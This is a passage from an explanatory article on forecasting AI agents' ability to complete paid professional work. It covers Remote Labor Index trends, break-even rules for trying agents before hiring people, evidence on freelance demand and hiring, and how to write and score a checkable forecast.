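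### Reasons to expect the pace to continue

The argument from cost assumes that prices stay constant, but they have been falling. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also says that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the cost, but this comparison is less informative because it used Fable's most expensive setting and Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. If the cost of a given result falls by two-thirds between models, a $150 budget soon buys what $450 bought before.

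AI may also be speeding up the research that produces it. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate from November that AI accelerates research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as three. The estimate is for an internal model about as capable as Mythos 5.2. Capabilities won't necessarily improve 1.9 times as fast, because returns to research may diminish. But a forecaster who expects the easy improvements to run out also has to account for the growing amount of research going into the hard ones.

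The simplest argument for continued progress is that many failures are no longer far from success. Fable 5's ring had bad prongs and its advertisement was too weak to deliver, but both were recognisably the right product. To reach 50%, a model needs to complete only 21 more projects than Fable 5.2 did, and at least that many of its 141 failures are probably within reach of the next generation of models.

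That argument is much weaker for the last fifth of the projects, where a missing skill or a client's particular taste may prevent success. It is therefore reasonable to expect a score of 50% soon but to be far less sure about 90%, regardless of which curve has fitted best so far.

Scores from the next few months should help show which curve fits best. For 10 March 2027, the refitted linear curve gives 54%, the logistic curve 67%, and the exponential curve an impossible 102%. The 13-point gap between the linear and logistic curves is about four times the sampling error of a single score, so the result could favour one of them if the evaluators use the same setup as in November and test at least one major new model before then.

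## From test scores to economic value

If the trend continues, agents may soon complete half of the RLI's projects. An architect would still have to decide whether to try an agent on the next floor plan before paying a person to draw it. That decision depends on prices as well as the score, because a failed attempt costs money, as does the time someone spends discovering the failure.

### When to try the agent first

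Suppose a client runs an agent on a project, checks the result, and hires a professional only if the result is unacceptable. Call the cost of the agent c, the cost of the review r, the professional's price H, and the agent's chance of success p. The client always pays for the agent and the review, and also pays the professional if the agent fails. The expected cost is therefore:

c + r + (1 − p)H

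Hiring the professional straight away costs H. Trying the agent first is cheaper if pH is greater than c + r, or in other words if:

p > (c + r)/H

The RLI (Mazeika et al.) reports a median project price of $200 and a mean of $633. The Center for AI Safety's budget limits for July 2026 give an upper bound on c, because the Center set them high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects. The assumed review cost of $30 pays for about 80 minutes at $22 an hour (the mean price divided by the mean number of hours).

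| | Budget limit | Break-even at $200 | Break-even at $633 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 40% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 90% | 28% | 15.8% |

At these costs, neither model was worth trying on every project. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but it was further from breaking even because its limit was three times as high.

The agents may have spent much less than their limits. An agent saves money only if it costs less than pH − r. For a $200 project, Fable 5 would have had to cost less than $1.60. Opus 4.8 would have lost money even if it had been free, because the expected saving of about $17 is less than the cost of the review. For a $633 project, the break-even costs are about $70 for Fable 5 and $23 for Opus 4.8.

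At the 41.3% success rate Fable 5.2 reached in November, an attempt would break even at a cost of $53 on the median project and about $231 on one with the mean price. If Fable 5.2 spent as much as Fable 5 was allowed to, it would be worth trying on the mean-priced project but not the median one. A client in a hurry would need a higher success rate, because running Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed doubles the price per token, according to Mowshowitz.

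Using the mean price assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The automation rate doesn't reveal whether this is true, because it counts every project equally. Mazeika and colleagues also defined a metric called dollars earned, which adds up the professionals' prices for the projects an agent completes. The projects are worth $143,991 in total.

### Knowing which projects will succeed

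An agent that loses money on average can still be worth using on some projects, if the client can tell which ones. Suppose a client has 100 projects that professionals would do for $200 each, and an agent would complete 16 of them. Each attempt costs $50, plus $30 for review. Trying the agent on all 100 costs $8,000 and saves $3,200 in professionals' fees, a loss of $4,800. If the client knew in advance which 16 the agent would complete, it would spend $1,280 and come out $1,920 ahead.

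Even a rough sorting of commissions by how likely the agent is to succeed can help. Suppose 20 of the 100 commissions are logos, and the agent succeeds on 60% of the logos and 5% of the rest. The overall success rate is still 16%, but if the office uses the agent only for logos, it spends $1,600 and saves $2,400, a gain of $800.

Scores by category would be more useful to a client than a slightly more accurate overall score. Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming work still often goes wrong, but gives no success rates by category. An architect could get a first estimate of the success rate for floor plans by testing the AI on a few old commissions.

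Another RLI metric, autoflation, is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if the client knows in advance which methods will succeed and uses the cheapest of them for each project. The formula assigns a failed AI attempt an infinite cost, so the client pays the professional's price for that project and nothing for the failed attempt. It also leaves out the cost of review. For the 100 commissions above, autoflation would be 12%, although an office that tried the agent on all of them would raise its costs by 24%. Autoflation is best read as the most that the tested agents could save.

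### Useful failures and missed errors

A failed deliverable can still be partly useful, and the client may miss some failures, but the simple rule accounts for neither possibility. An agent may draw a good floor plan and a poor bathroom, and the architect can then keep the plan. It may also draw a wall 20 centimetres too long, and the client may not find out until the new shower doesn't fit.

Let d be the average saving from a failed draft that the reviewer catches, counting useless drafts as zero. Let m be the share of failures that the review misses, and E the damage each of these causes on top of the cost of having a professional redo the work. On average, a failure is then worth

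k = (1 − m)d − mE

and the break-even rule becomes:

p > (c + r − k)/(H − k)

For a $200 project with a $50 agent and $30 of review, the original threshold was 40%. If a failed draft saves the professional $40 of work on average and the review catches every failure, the threshold falls to 25%. But if the review misses one failure in ten and each missed failure causes $1,000 of damage, the threshold rises to about 55%, so missed errors can outweigh the value of the drafts. Since professionals also make mistakes that clients overlook, m should include only the additional failures that come from using the agent.

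Good drafts can make an agent worth using even if it never finishes a project. On a $633 project, a draft that saves a fifth of the professional's work is worth $127, more than the $80 spent on the agent and the review. The agent's automation rate would still be zero. This is one reason people may find AI useful well before it scores highly on a test of finished work.

Missed errors should do more damage as the agent's work becomes more polished. Anyone would notice an empty folder, but GPT-5.5's generated picture of the bathroom might fool someone. A forecaster who expects the next generation of models to have a higher p therefore shouldn't assume that m will stay the same.

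### What review costs in practice

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The average task took an expert 404 minutes, worth $361, and reviewing a deliverable took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert and cost less than a dollar per task, so the savings would look very large if the calculation left out review.

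The model's work was at least as good as the professional's in about 39% of comparisons. If an expert reviews each deliverable and redoes the task when the model's work is worse, the average time falls only from 404 minutes to about 360, and the average cost from $361 to about $307. With GPT-4o, an older model that won or tied about one comparison in eight, the same procedure took longer and cost more than having the expert do everything. This is consistent with the break-even rule, since the $86 review cost is 24% of $361 and GPT-4o won or tied less often than that.

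Patwardhan and colleagues also considered running the model again after each failure until it succeeds. The expected cost is then (c + r)/p, which has the same break-even point as before but saves more above it. For GPT-5, the cost falls to about $223. The formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. On tasks like those GPT-6 Astra failed every time in Google's Android test, retrying would probably only add to the cost.

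By this calculation, the average task would cost about $141 if GPT-5.5, with its win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, cost as much to run and review as GPT-5 did. With a perfect model, it would still cost $87, nearly all of it for review. Better models would then save little more unless people could check the work faster or safely stop checking it.

These figures leave out both corrections from the previous section. They understate the model's value where the expert could have repaired its draft or where the losing draft was good enough to use, and overstate it where a reviewer would have missed a serious mistake.

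### People and agents on the same task

The rule so far assumes that the agent finishes before anyone looks at the result, but a professional can also work with the agent throughout. The agent then pays for itself if it saves enough of the professional's usual hours to cover its cost. On a $200 project, a $50 agent must save more than 25% of those hours and a $150 agent more than 75%. On a $633 project, the thresholds are 8% and 24%. These are easier to meet than the success rates in the first table because the agent doesn't have to complete the whole job.

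*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with people working with agents. Its 388 tasks are set in simulated workspaces for five roles, including a logistics manager and a backend developer, with 20,476 files in total. The tasks depend on information spread across several files, sometimes including outdated versions. The best combination of scaffold and model met nearly 60% of the grading criteria, while people working with agents met 80.7%. Each task has 19 criteria on average, so the agent alone missed about eight per task and people with agents missed about four.

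The gap is good evidence that people still contributed something, but it doesn't show how much the agents contributed. Measuring that would require the same people's score without agents and the hours each group took. Agents might be worth paying for if they helped people do better work in the same time, but if the work were only as good, they would just add to the cost.

Costs can also vary a lot between agents with similar results. Tang and colleagues report that DeepAgent with MiniMax-M2.7 used up to 0.61 million tokens per task and averaged a pass rate of only about 45%. They also cite a survey in which 49% of companies named the cost of running models as the main obstacle to using more agents. A forecaster who assumes c is negligible because a chatbot subscription is cheap may therefore be wrong about agents that work for hours.

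### Why value can rise slowly and then quickly

For the client with a $200 project and $80 of agent and review costs, a rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 39% makes no difference, because hiring the professional is still cheaper. Above 40%, each further percentage point saves $2 per project, so the client saves $40 at 60% and $80 at 80%. Other clients have different thresholds, so the effect on a whole market would be more gradual.

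A second threshold comes when the client can stop checking the work. If reviewing a deliverable costs r and each unreviewed failure costs E, skipping review saves money when (1 − p)E is less than r, where p is the success rate. With $30 of review and $1,000 of damage, p must be above 97%. The volume of work can then also grow beyond what people have time to review. Epoch AI's basic charts may be close to this point, since Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first attempt.

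Once a step no longer needs repair, another step limits the work. An architect who gets drawings in minutes still has to visit the site and find out what the client wants. *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) reports that some clients' agents have reached such a limit and posted jobs on Upwork for people to do what the agents could not. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, says these agents have had little success so far, though she expects more of them.

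Economists call tasks like the site visit weak links. The term comes from Charles I. Jones's work on development, in which a problem in one part of production limits what the other parts can achieve. In the simplest version, a business needs every task in fixed proportions. Suppose a commission takes an architect ten hours, six of which go to drawing, modelling and rendering. If an agent takes over those six hours of work, the architect can finish 2.5 times as many commissions. Making the agent a thousand times faster would not increase that number, because each commission still takes four hours of the architect's time.

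Automating a share a of the hours multiplies the possible output by 1/(1 − a). Automating 50% of the hours doubles output, and automating 90% increases it tenfold. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it again. Steady progress in automating tasks would therefore raise output slowly at first and then suddenly. The bankers, consultants and lawyers whom Vidgen and colleagues surveyed spent 47% of their time on core professional work. By this formula, agents that took over all of that work would less than double these professionals' output.

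The other account is the O-ring theory, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together. This is the same product rule, which Kremer used to study wages. Improving one step is worth more when the others go well.

Suppose an architect works out what a client wants, an AI agent draws the design, and the client pays $1,000 only if both steps are right. One architect understands the client's wishes correctly 80% of the time, another 95%. If the agent's drawings are right 40% of the time, the better architect is worth only $60 more per commission on average. If they are right 95% of the time, the difference is about $143. Better agents would therefore make good architects more valuable, unless the agents also learn to work out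 what the client wants, in which case the better architect's advantage disappears.

The theory also gives a reason to be slow to automate a cheap step in an expensive project. Suppose a $200 floor plan is part of a $100,000 renovation, and a wrong plan that nobody catches ruins the renovation. Replacing a draughtsman who is right 99% of the time with an agent that is right 95% of the time saves at most $200 and adds $4,000 of expected losses. The size of the surrounding project belongs in E. This is consistent with the expensive project's lower threshold in the first table, where H was the price of the work the agent replaced and a review caught the failures.

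### Reorganising the work

Both accounts treat the list of tasks as fixed. Critics can reply that companies choose how to divide up work and could redesign jobs around what AI does well. For example, an architect might show a client 20 quick sketches to react to instead of one polished plan, and so spend less time on questions at the start. If many jobs can change this way, bottlenecks will not last as long as a list of today's tasks suggests.

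Interviews by Anthropic's economists provide some evidence for this. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that they spoke to people at 58 American companies, from dental practices to investment funds. The companies that seemed to benefit most had reorganised the work around AI and given employees responsibility for whole processes. Software developers, for example, also helped design the product and talked to customers. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that without it they would need, on average, four times as many staff.

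The interviews also show why reorganising is slow. Attempts to impose automation from above often stalled because building a good system requires help from the experts whose work it would replace. Some companies bought AI software that newer models made obsolete within months. One manager complained that employees used the ten hours a week they saved to walk their dogs. AI was clearly valuable to those employees, but that value would not appear in the company's output.

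The start-ups' estimate is weaker evidence than it sounds. The founders were guessing how many people they would otherwise have employed, and a company that began with AI never had to change an existing organisation. All 58 companies were also Anthropic's customers. The objection is still good against forecasts that treat a current bottleneck as fixed for ten years. It is less convincing over one or two years, particularly for work where clients or building regulations require the designer to deliver specific things.

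### Effects on freelance work

Freelance markets should react early because a client can stop ordering without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's interviews with 58 companies fit this expectation. Only two companies had eliminated a job entirely and laid someone off, but nine had cut back on contractors. One financial company had dropped well over a hundred foreign data processors and developers. This work, like the freelance projects in the RLI, had already been described precisely enough to give to someone outside the company, which also makes it easier to give to an AI.

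The earliest evidence comes from comparing types of work before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job postings on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Postings for work that is easy to automate fell by 21% compared with postings for manual-intensive work. The comparison removes any change that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in freelance hiring. It can't remove changes that particularly affected writing and programming around the same time, such as unrelated cost-cutting at technology companies in late 2022.

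Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed the market for longer. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that they analyzed 2.26 million contracts completed by 49,610 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. The two studies used different platforms or samples and different measures of demand, so the smaller figure doesn't mean the market recovered.

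Siddiq and Zhang also found that, in the exposed categories, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got work, while the hourly rate became more useful. One explanation is that clients see less difference between skilled and unskilled freelancers when both can use AI. Another is that AI lets anyone write an impressive profile, so clients stopped trusting profiles. The overall pattern of hiring fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the value of skill changed or only how clients recognise it.

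Small jobs seem to have declined most. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Upwork's management said in early 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less. In the first half of the year, entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3%, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. Only the difference of about ten points is specific to entry-level work, so it would be a mistake to attribute the full 29.3% to AI's effect on beginners.

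Under the break-even rule, cheap projects need the highest success rate only if the agent and the review cost the same for every project. A chatbot can write a $40 product description for almost nothing, and the client can check the text in a few minutes. If the review is worth $3, a success rate of 8% is enough. A $200 floor plan may take hours of computing and an hour of checking. The first jobs to disappear should therefore be the ones that are cheap to check, and these often have low prices too.

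### Bigger budgets for AI work

MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports figures from the November study by OpenAI and Upwork. Fixed-price budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same subcategory and month, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Among hourly contracts that led to recorded work, the AI-related ones involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The budgets therefore seem to be larger mainly because the projects involve more work.

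This comparison can't show that AI caused the larger budgets, because clients who already had large, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for AI in the posting. It also covers only posted projects, so it omits work that freelancers lost because a client used AI instead, such as making a logo with ChatGPT. Total demand could therefore fall even while budgets for AI projects grow.

Upwork (2026) published other figures in July that suggest more work and lower prices. Contracts for generative-AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. These figures imply that total earnings in the category rose by about 65%, though individual freelancers may still have earned less if many more people competed for the contracts. Professional services in which experts use AI grew by 72%, and earnings there rose by 22%.

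Upwork also reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't use AI. This may overstate what AI adds, because freelancers who were already better paid may have adopted it first. A better study would compare how freelancers' hourly earnings changed after they began using AI with the change over the same period for similar freelancers who didn't. Upwork also has an interest in the conclusion that companies need skilled freelancers to get value from AI.

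### Effects on hiring

Vacancies provide a broader measure. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, based on vacancies registered with the French employment service. In the third quarter of 2026, growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch was 12.4% lower for a job with ten percentage points more exposure to AI than for other jobs in the same sector. The figures for Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. The gap affected experienced workers as well as beginners.

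Because the comparison is between jobs in the same sector, a slump in construction or banking can't explain the decline. The researchers also found no significant relationship before ChatGPT. But they say they cannot isolate AI's contribution. For example, offices may have hired too many people in exposed jobs during the pandemic and then needed fewer. The decline began in the third quarter of 2023, when no agent could have done these jobs alone. If AI caused a decline that early, it probably did so by helping with parts of the work or through employers' expectations about later models.

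Anthropic studied the same question by interviewing employers. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, mostly by not creating positions that growth would otherwise have required. Vacancy data can't provide this evidence about motives. But managers may find it easier to attribute reduced hiring to AI than to weak sales, and a sample of 58 customers of an AI company can't show how common the practice is.

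The freelance figures also end too early to show how agents that complete whole projects affect demand. Siddiq and Zhang's data stop in March 2026, and the price comparison by OpenAI and Upwork stops in April, when the best agent on the RLI completed 4.17% of the projects. The effects up to then must have come almost entirely from people using AI for small jobs or parts of larger ones. To detect the effect of agents like Fable 5.2, researchers could compare postings since November 2026 in categories where such agents often succeed with postings in categories where they usually fail. They would need the RLI's scores by category to do this.

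## Writing a forecast and scoring it

An architect who knows the success rate at which an agent pays for itself will also want to forecast when agents will reach it. The forecast has to be specific enough that someone else can later check whether it came true. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote three such forecasts about tasks from his job.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Ho picked tasks he expected to be hard for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it. He counted an attempt as a success if he would want to use the result.

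| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | Working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable draft with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | mid-2028 |

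The economic model simulates how AI automation affects growth. It has more than 40 parameters and can become numerically unstable. Claude Code had the research paper, the original web page and a description of each graph. It quickly built a working site, but the site lacked the mode for comparing two sets of parameters, and many of its predictions were far from the real model's.

Because this was a well-defined software task, Ho started from METR's time horizons. The best 50% horizon was then about six hours, and two doublings a year would bring it to about a day, or 24 hours, by December. He guessed the task would take a person several days. But METR counts hours of work, so 24 hours is three working days. If Ho meant working days, the trend alone would put the probability of success by December not far below 50%. His 10% forecast therefore depends mostly on the difficulty of this particular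 task. Getting the simulation right takes many rounds of inspecting graphs, and some bugs appear only when many people try the site.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write its own version of an article Ho had already published about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Its first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey's questions, and explained one of the forecasters' errors with claims it didn't justify. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added the graphs, but new errors appeared, and Ho would rather have started again.

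Ho knew of no trend to extrapolate for articles, so he weighed the reasons to expect fast or slow progress. AI writing had improved a lot, and many of the draft's faults came from data analysis, graphing and a lack of context, all of which he expected to improve. However, good writing is hard to measure and therefore hard to train for, and AI companies have more to gain from programming. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with a median of around $70,000, which makes total wages in software about nine times as high. Ho found the case for slow progress stronger.

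Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text at once, so it read the text one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas got further, but at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent invented footnotes to more than 10,000 subscribers.

Ho started here from METR's horizons for visual computer use, which are much shorter than those for software. An agent with a five-hour software horizon would have a visual computer use horizon of between three and seven and a half minutes. Reaching two hours from there takes four or five doublings. At two doublings a year, that would happen between February and October 2028, a range that includes Ho's forecast of mid-2028. Companies also have a strong incentive to improve computer use, since billions of people use computers.

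### What has happened since

The forecasts for the end of 2026 are still open. Hong and colleagues extended Ho's experiment in October but reported on other tasks, so it is unclear whether agents can now do his original three.

Some of his inputs have changed, though. Opus 4.6, which came out the same week as his article, turned out to have a software horizon of about 12 hours, twice his starting value. At his assumed pace, that alone would bring the date for the web interface forward by half a year, to around mid-2027. Computer use has improved too, but no published score shows whether an agent can handle Substack's footnotes. There is less reason to change the date for the article, because although basic charts are now a smaller obstacle, in October models were still weak at work that requires judgement.

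A newsroom experiment is the closest thing to a retest of the article task. In *The reporter who tried to replace herself with a bot*, Markianos describes spending 20 hours in February building a Claude-based agent to write her section of a technology newsletter. The section explains a news story and collects online reactions to it. She gave the agent a style guide and many examples. At first it missed important information because it skipped links her team had marked as used. A later version was good enough for a blind test, but her editor, Casey Newton, correctly picked out the human version. The agent had written seven sentences of commentary where she had written three. When she asked it to be concise, it left out all the commentary.

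Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before she had finished. She had the old and new models write the same news item in the same setup, and hid which model had written which version. She clearly preferred the new model's version, although about half of it still needed cutting. The comparison covers only one item and one judge, but it isolates the effect of the model.

The follow-up about six months later did not repeat the February assignment. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* reports that Markianos gave Fable 5 a larger job, writing columns and editing drafts as Newton does. The model had nearly six years of articles and a record of Newton's edits to learn from. After some help, it wrote a column she considered pretty good, but it made about one factual error in every two columns. She found about 30% of its editing comments useful, compared with about 95% of Newton's. The model,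 the job and the background material had all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone. Giving Fable 5 the February assignment as well would have isolated the effect of changing the model.

The column is a reason to put the chance for Ho's article somewhat above 5%. It isn't a strong one, because Ho's article also required data analysis and graphs.

### How good the forecasts have been

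The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

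The experts' forecast was too low, seemingly by years, but the size of the error is uncertain. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The 95% interval for five out of 15 runs from roughly 15% to 58%. The problems also change over time, and the question counts the best score on any set, so one easy set could determine the outcome.

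*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeds only the public's median. The figure of about four hours given earlier for the same model exceeds all three, so a question like this should name the exact source and version that will be used to resolve it.

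The same bias appeared in an older tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores AI later reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The three mistakes aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all three tests.

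A more optimistic group did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the article that Claude had tried to recreate for Ho, covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
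| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some forecasts overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the group's staff ranked between 10th and 41st in this survey, but each did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, and has since graded the scenario's predictions. A reader of the group's blog was surprised at how badly the prediction for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up its users' work, had scored.

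Uplift is hard to grade because estimates of it vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff whose answers averaged 4 times. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, settled on a speedup of 2 times for coding.

Forecasts of general human-level AI are even harder to score because most of their dates are years away. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how the dates given by well-known researchers and the forecasting site Metaculus changed between 2023 and April 2026. Such dates can move in either direction within months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that he was finishing his research into why experts' dates had moved later when opinion reversed. When forecasters move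 a date later, they now think the old one was too early, but that judgment may also be wrong.

People underestimated narrow test scores in the institute's surveys, and they overestimated broad effects such as uplift and public concern. But forecasters underestimated revenue, which is also a broad effect, by almost half. This was partly because the survey used an outdated baseline, giving combined revenue as $4.7 billion when the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even so, tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

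Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, made errors opposite to those in the supposed pattern. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark in 2025 and predicted $17 billion in revenue. The evidence for a general pattern is therefore weak, because it consists of a few outcomes, most of them from one year, and forecasters erred in different directions.

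The RLI lies between a narrow score and an economic effect, and one crowd's forecast of it was too low. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* had a median forecast of about 30% for the end of the year and gave about a one-in-three chance to a score of 40% or more. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November.

### A forecast that someone else can check

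The market's rules are a good model for a private forecast. They specify which official sources count and what happens if a new version of the test appears, and they make one person responsible for the final decision. They also require that the agent's computing cost no more than the wages for the same work. A score of 41.3% might not count in full if the agent exceeded this limit.

An architect could write a similar forecast for a small floor-plan commission that Fable 5.2 has just failed:

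| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | One private commission: from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, produce a dimensioned floor plan, two furniture layouts, a 3D model and three renders of the bathroom |
| Setup | The highest-scoring agent on the RLI that the office can buy on 1 June 2027, on a desktop with Blender and FreeCAD; one attempt, no human help |
| Budget | $150 and 24 hours |
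| Grader | Three architects who did not work on the original and who open every file |
| Success standard | At least two would send the files to the client unchanged |
| Date | 30 June 2027 |
| Probability | 40% |
| What would change it | Raise to 65% if a new model keeps the plan, 3D model and renders consistent in four of five trials after a measurement changes; lower to 20% if the next two major models still fail at this |

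The 40% combines three estimates. One uses projects that the best agent had recently failed as a comparison class. Fable 5 failed 202 RLI projects in July 2026, and four months later Fable 5.2 completed 61 more projects than Fable 5 had. If Fable 5.2 also completed everything Fable 5 had, it completed about 30% of the projects Fable 5 failed. If agents complete the remaining projects at the same rate, they will have completed about half of them by the end of June.

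The logistic curve from the section on extrapolation gives a higher number for that date, an RLI score of 84%, which means completing 73% of the projects that Fable 5.2 now fails. A straight line would give 41%.

Considering why the agent failed gives a lower estimate. Suppose the architect finds that the agent draws each part well but doesn't update a changed measurement in every file, and that Fable 5.2 is no better at this than Fable 5.1. The architect might then put the chance of success at 25%. This estimate is a judgement, and the other two can't replace it because they assume the floor plan is a typical failed project.

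The result depends on how much weight each estimate receives:

| Weights (class / trend / cause) | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Equal | 49% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 59% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 40% |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 43% |

The last row is the most reasonable here. The class and the trend both depend heavily on the November jump in the RLI score, so equal weights would count that jump twice. The same weights give 35% with the straight line instead of the logistic curve. The architect rounds 43% down to 40% because three architects who open every file will probably be stricter than the RLI's graders.

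The diagnosis can affect the forecast more than the weights do. If the agent had failed only because a program was missing, the architect might have set the estimate from the cause at 80%, and the figure in the last row would be 71%. The break-even rule determines whether a 40% chance is worth paying for.

### Scoring it and testing again

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For the 40% forecast:

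| Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The architects accept the files | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| They reject the files | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 |

A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 40%, a forecaster who says 40% will average 0.24, while one who says 10% to sound sure will average 0.33.

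A single score shows little about a forecaster's skill, so forecasters average many. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports an average of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best AI model in its sample. Superforecasters still did better. Averages are comparable only on the same questions, because easy questions produce low scores. Even a good average doesn't prove skill. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* warns that a model can do decently on ForecastBench by copying prediction market prices.

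Vague wording can affect a forecast's score more than the forecaster's skill does. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews these forecasts as of 13 August. Clearly, AI had solved the hardest problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad and was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. The outcomes of two other forecasts were unclear. Agents seemed to have every skill needed to organize a child's birthday party, but nobody had documented one doing it. They had also proved new mathematical results, but the forecast was for a publishable paper, and several people doubted that agents could explain their results well enough.

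The rulings on the party and the paper alone can change Cotra's average score fourfold. If the other eight go as her probabilities suggest, her average is 0.04 when the party counts as a success and the paper doesn't, and 0.16 when the reverse is true. Cotra also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Her finding that milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than she expected may therefore not apply to messier work.

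The architect should rerun the commission whenever a major new model comes out, and at least every three months. If the odds of success grow as fast as they have on the RLI, a success rate of 25% would rise to 43% in three months, so an older result may be badly out of date. Each round should repeat the original setup exactly and then add a run with the best current setup, to separate progress in models from progress in tools. The architect should record any new probability and its date beside the old one, and score both. The architect should also keep the commission private and not let the agent see the graders' comments, because otherwise a later success might only show that the agent had learned the answer.

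### Publishing a low score

Old claims about AI performance stay in circulation after newer models score higher. In July 2026, the Scale Labs leaderboard still included the statement "Current agents perform near the floor" on the same page as Fable 5's 15.8%. On 8 November, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cited 2.5% as the best agent's score on the RLI, although GPT-6 Astra had already scored 20.8%.

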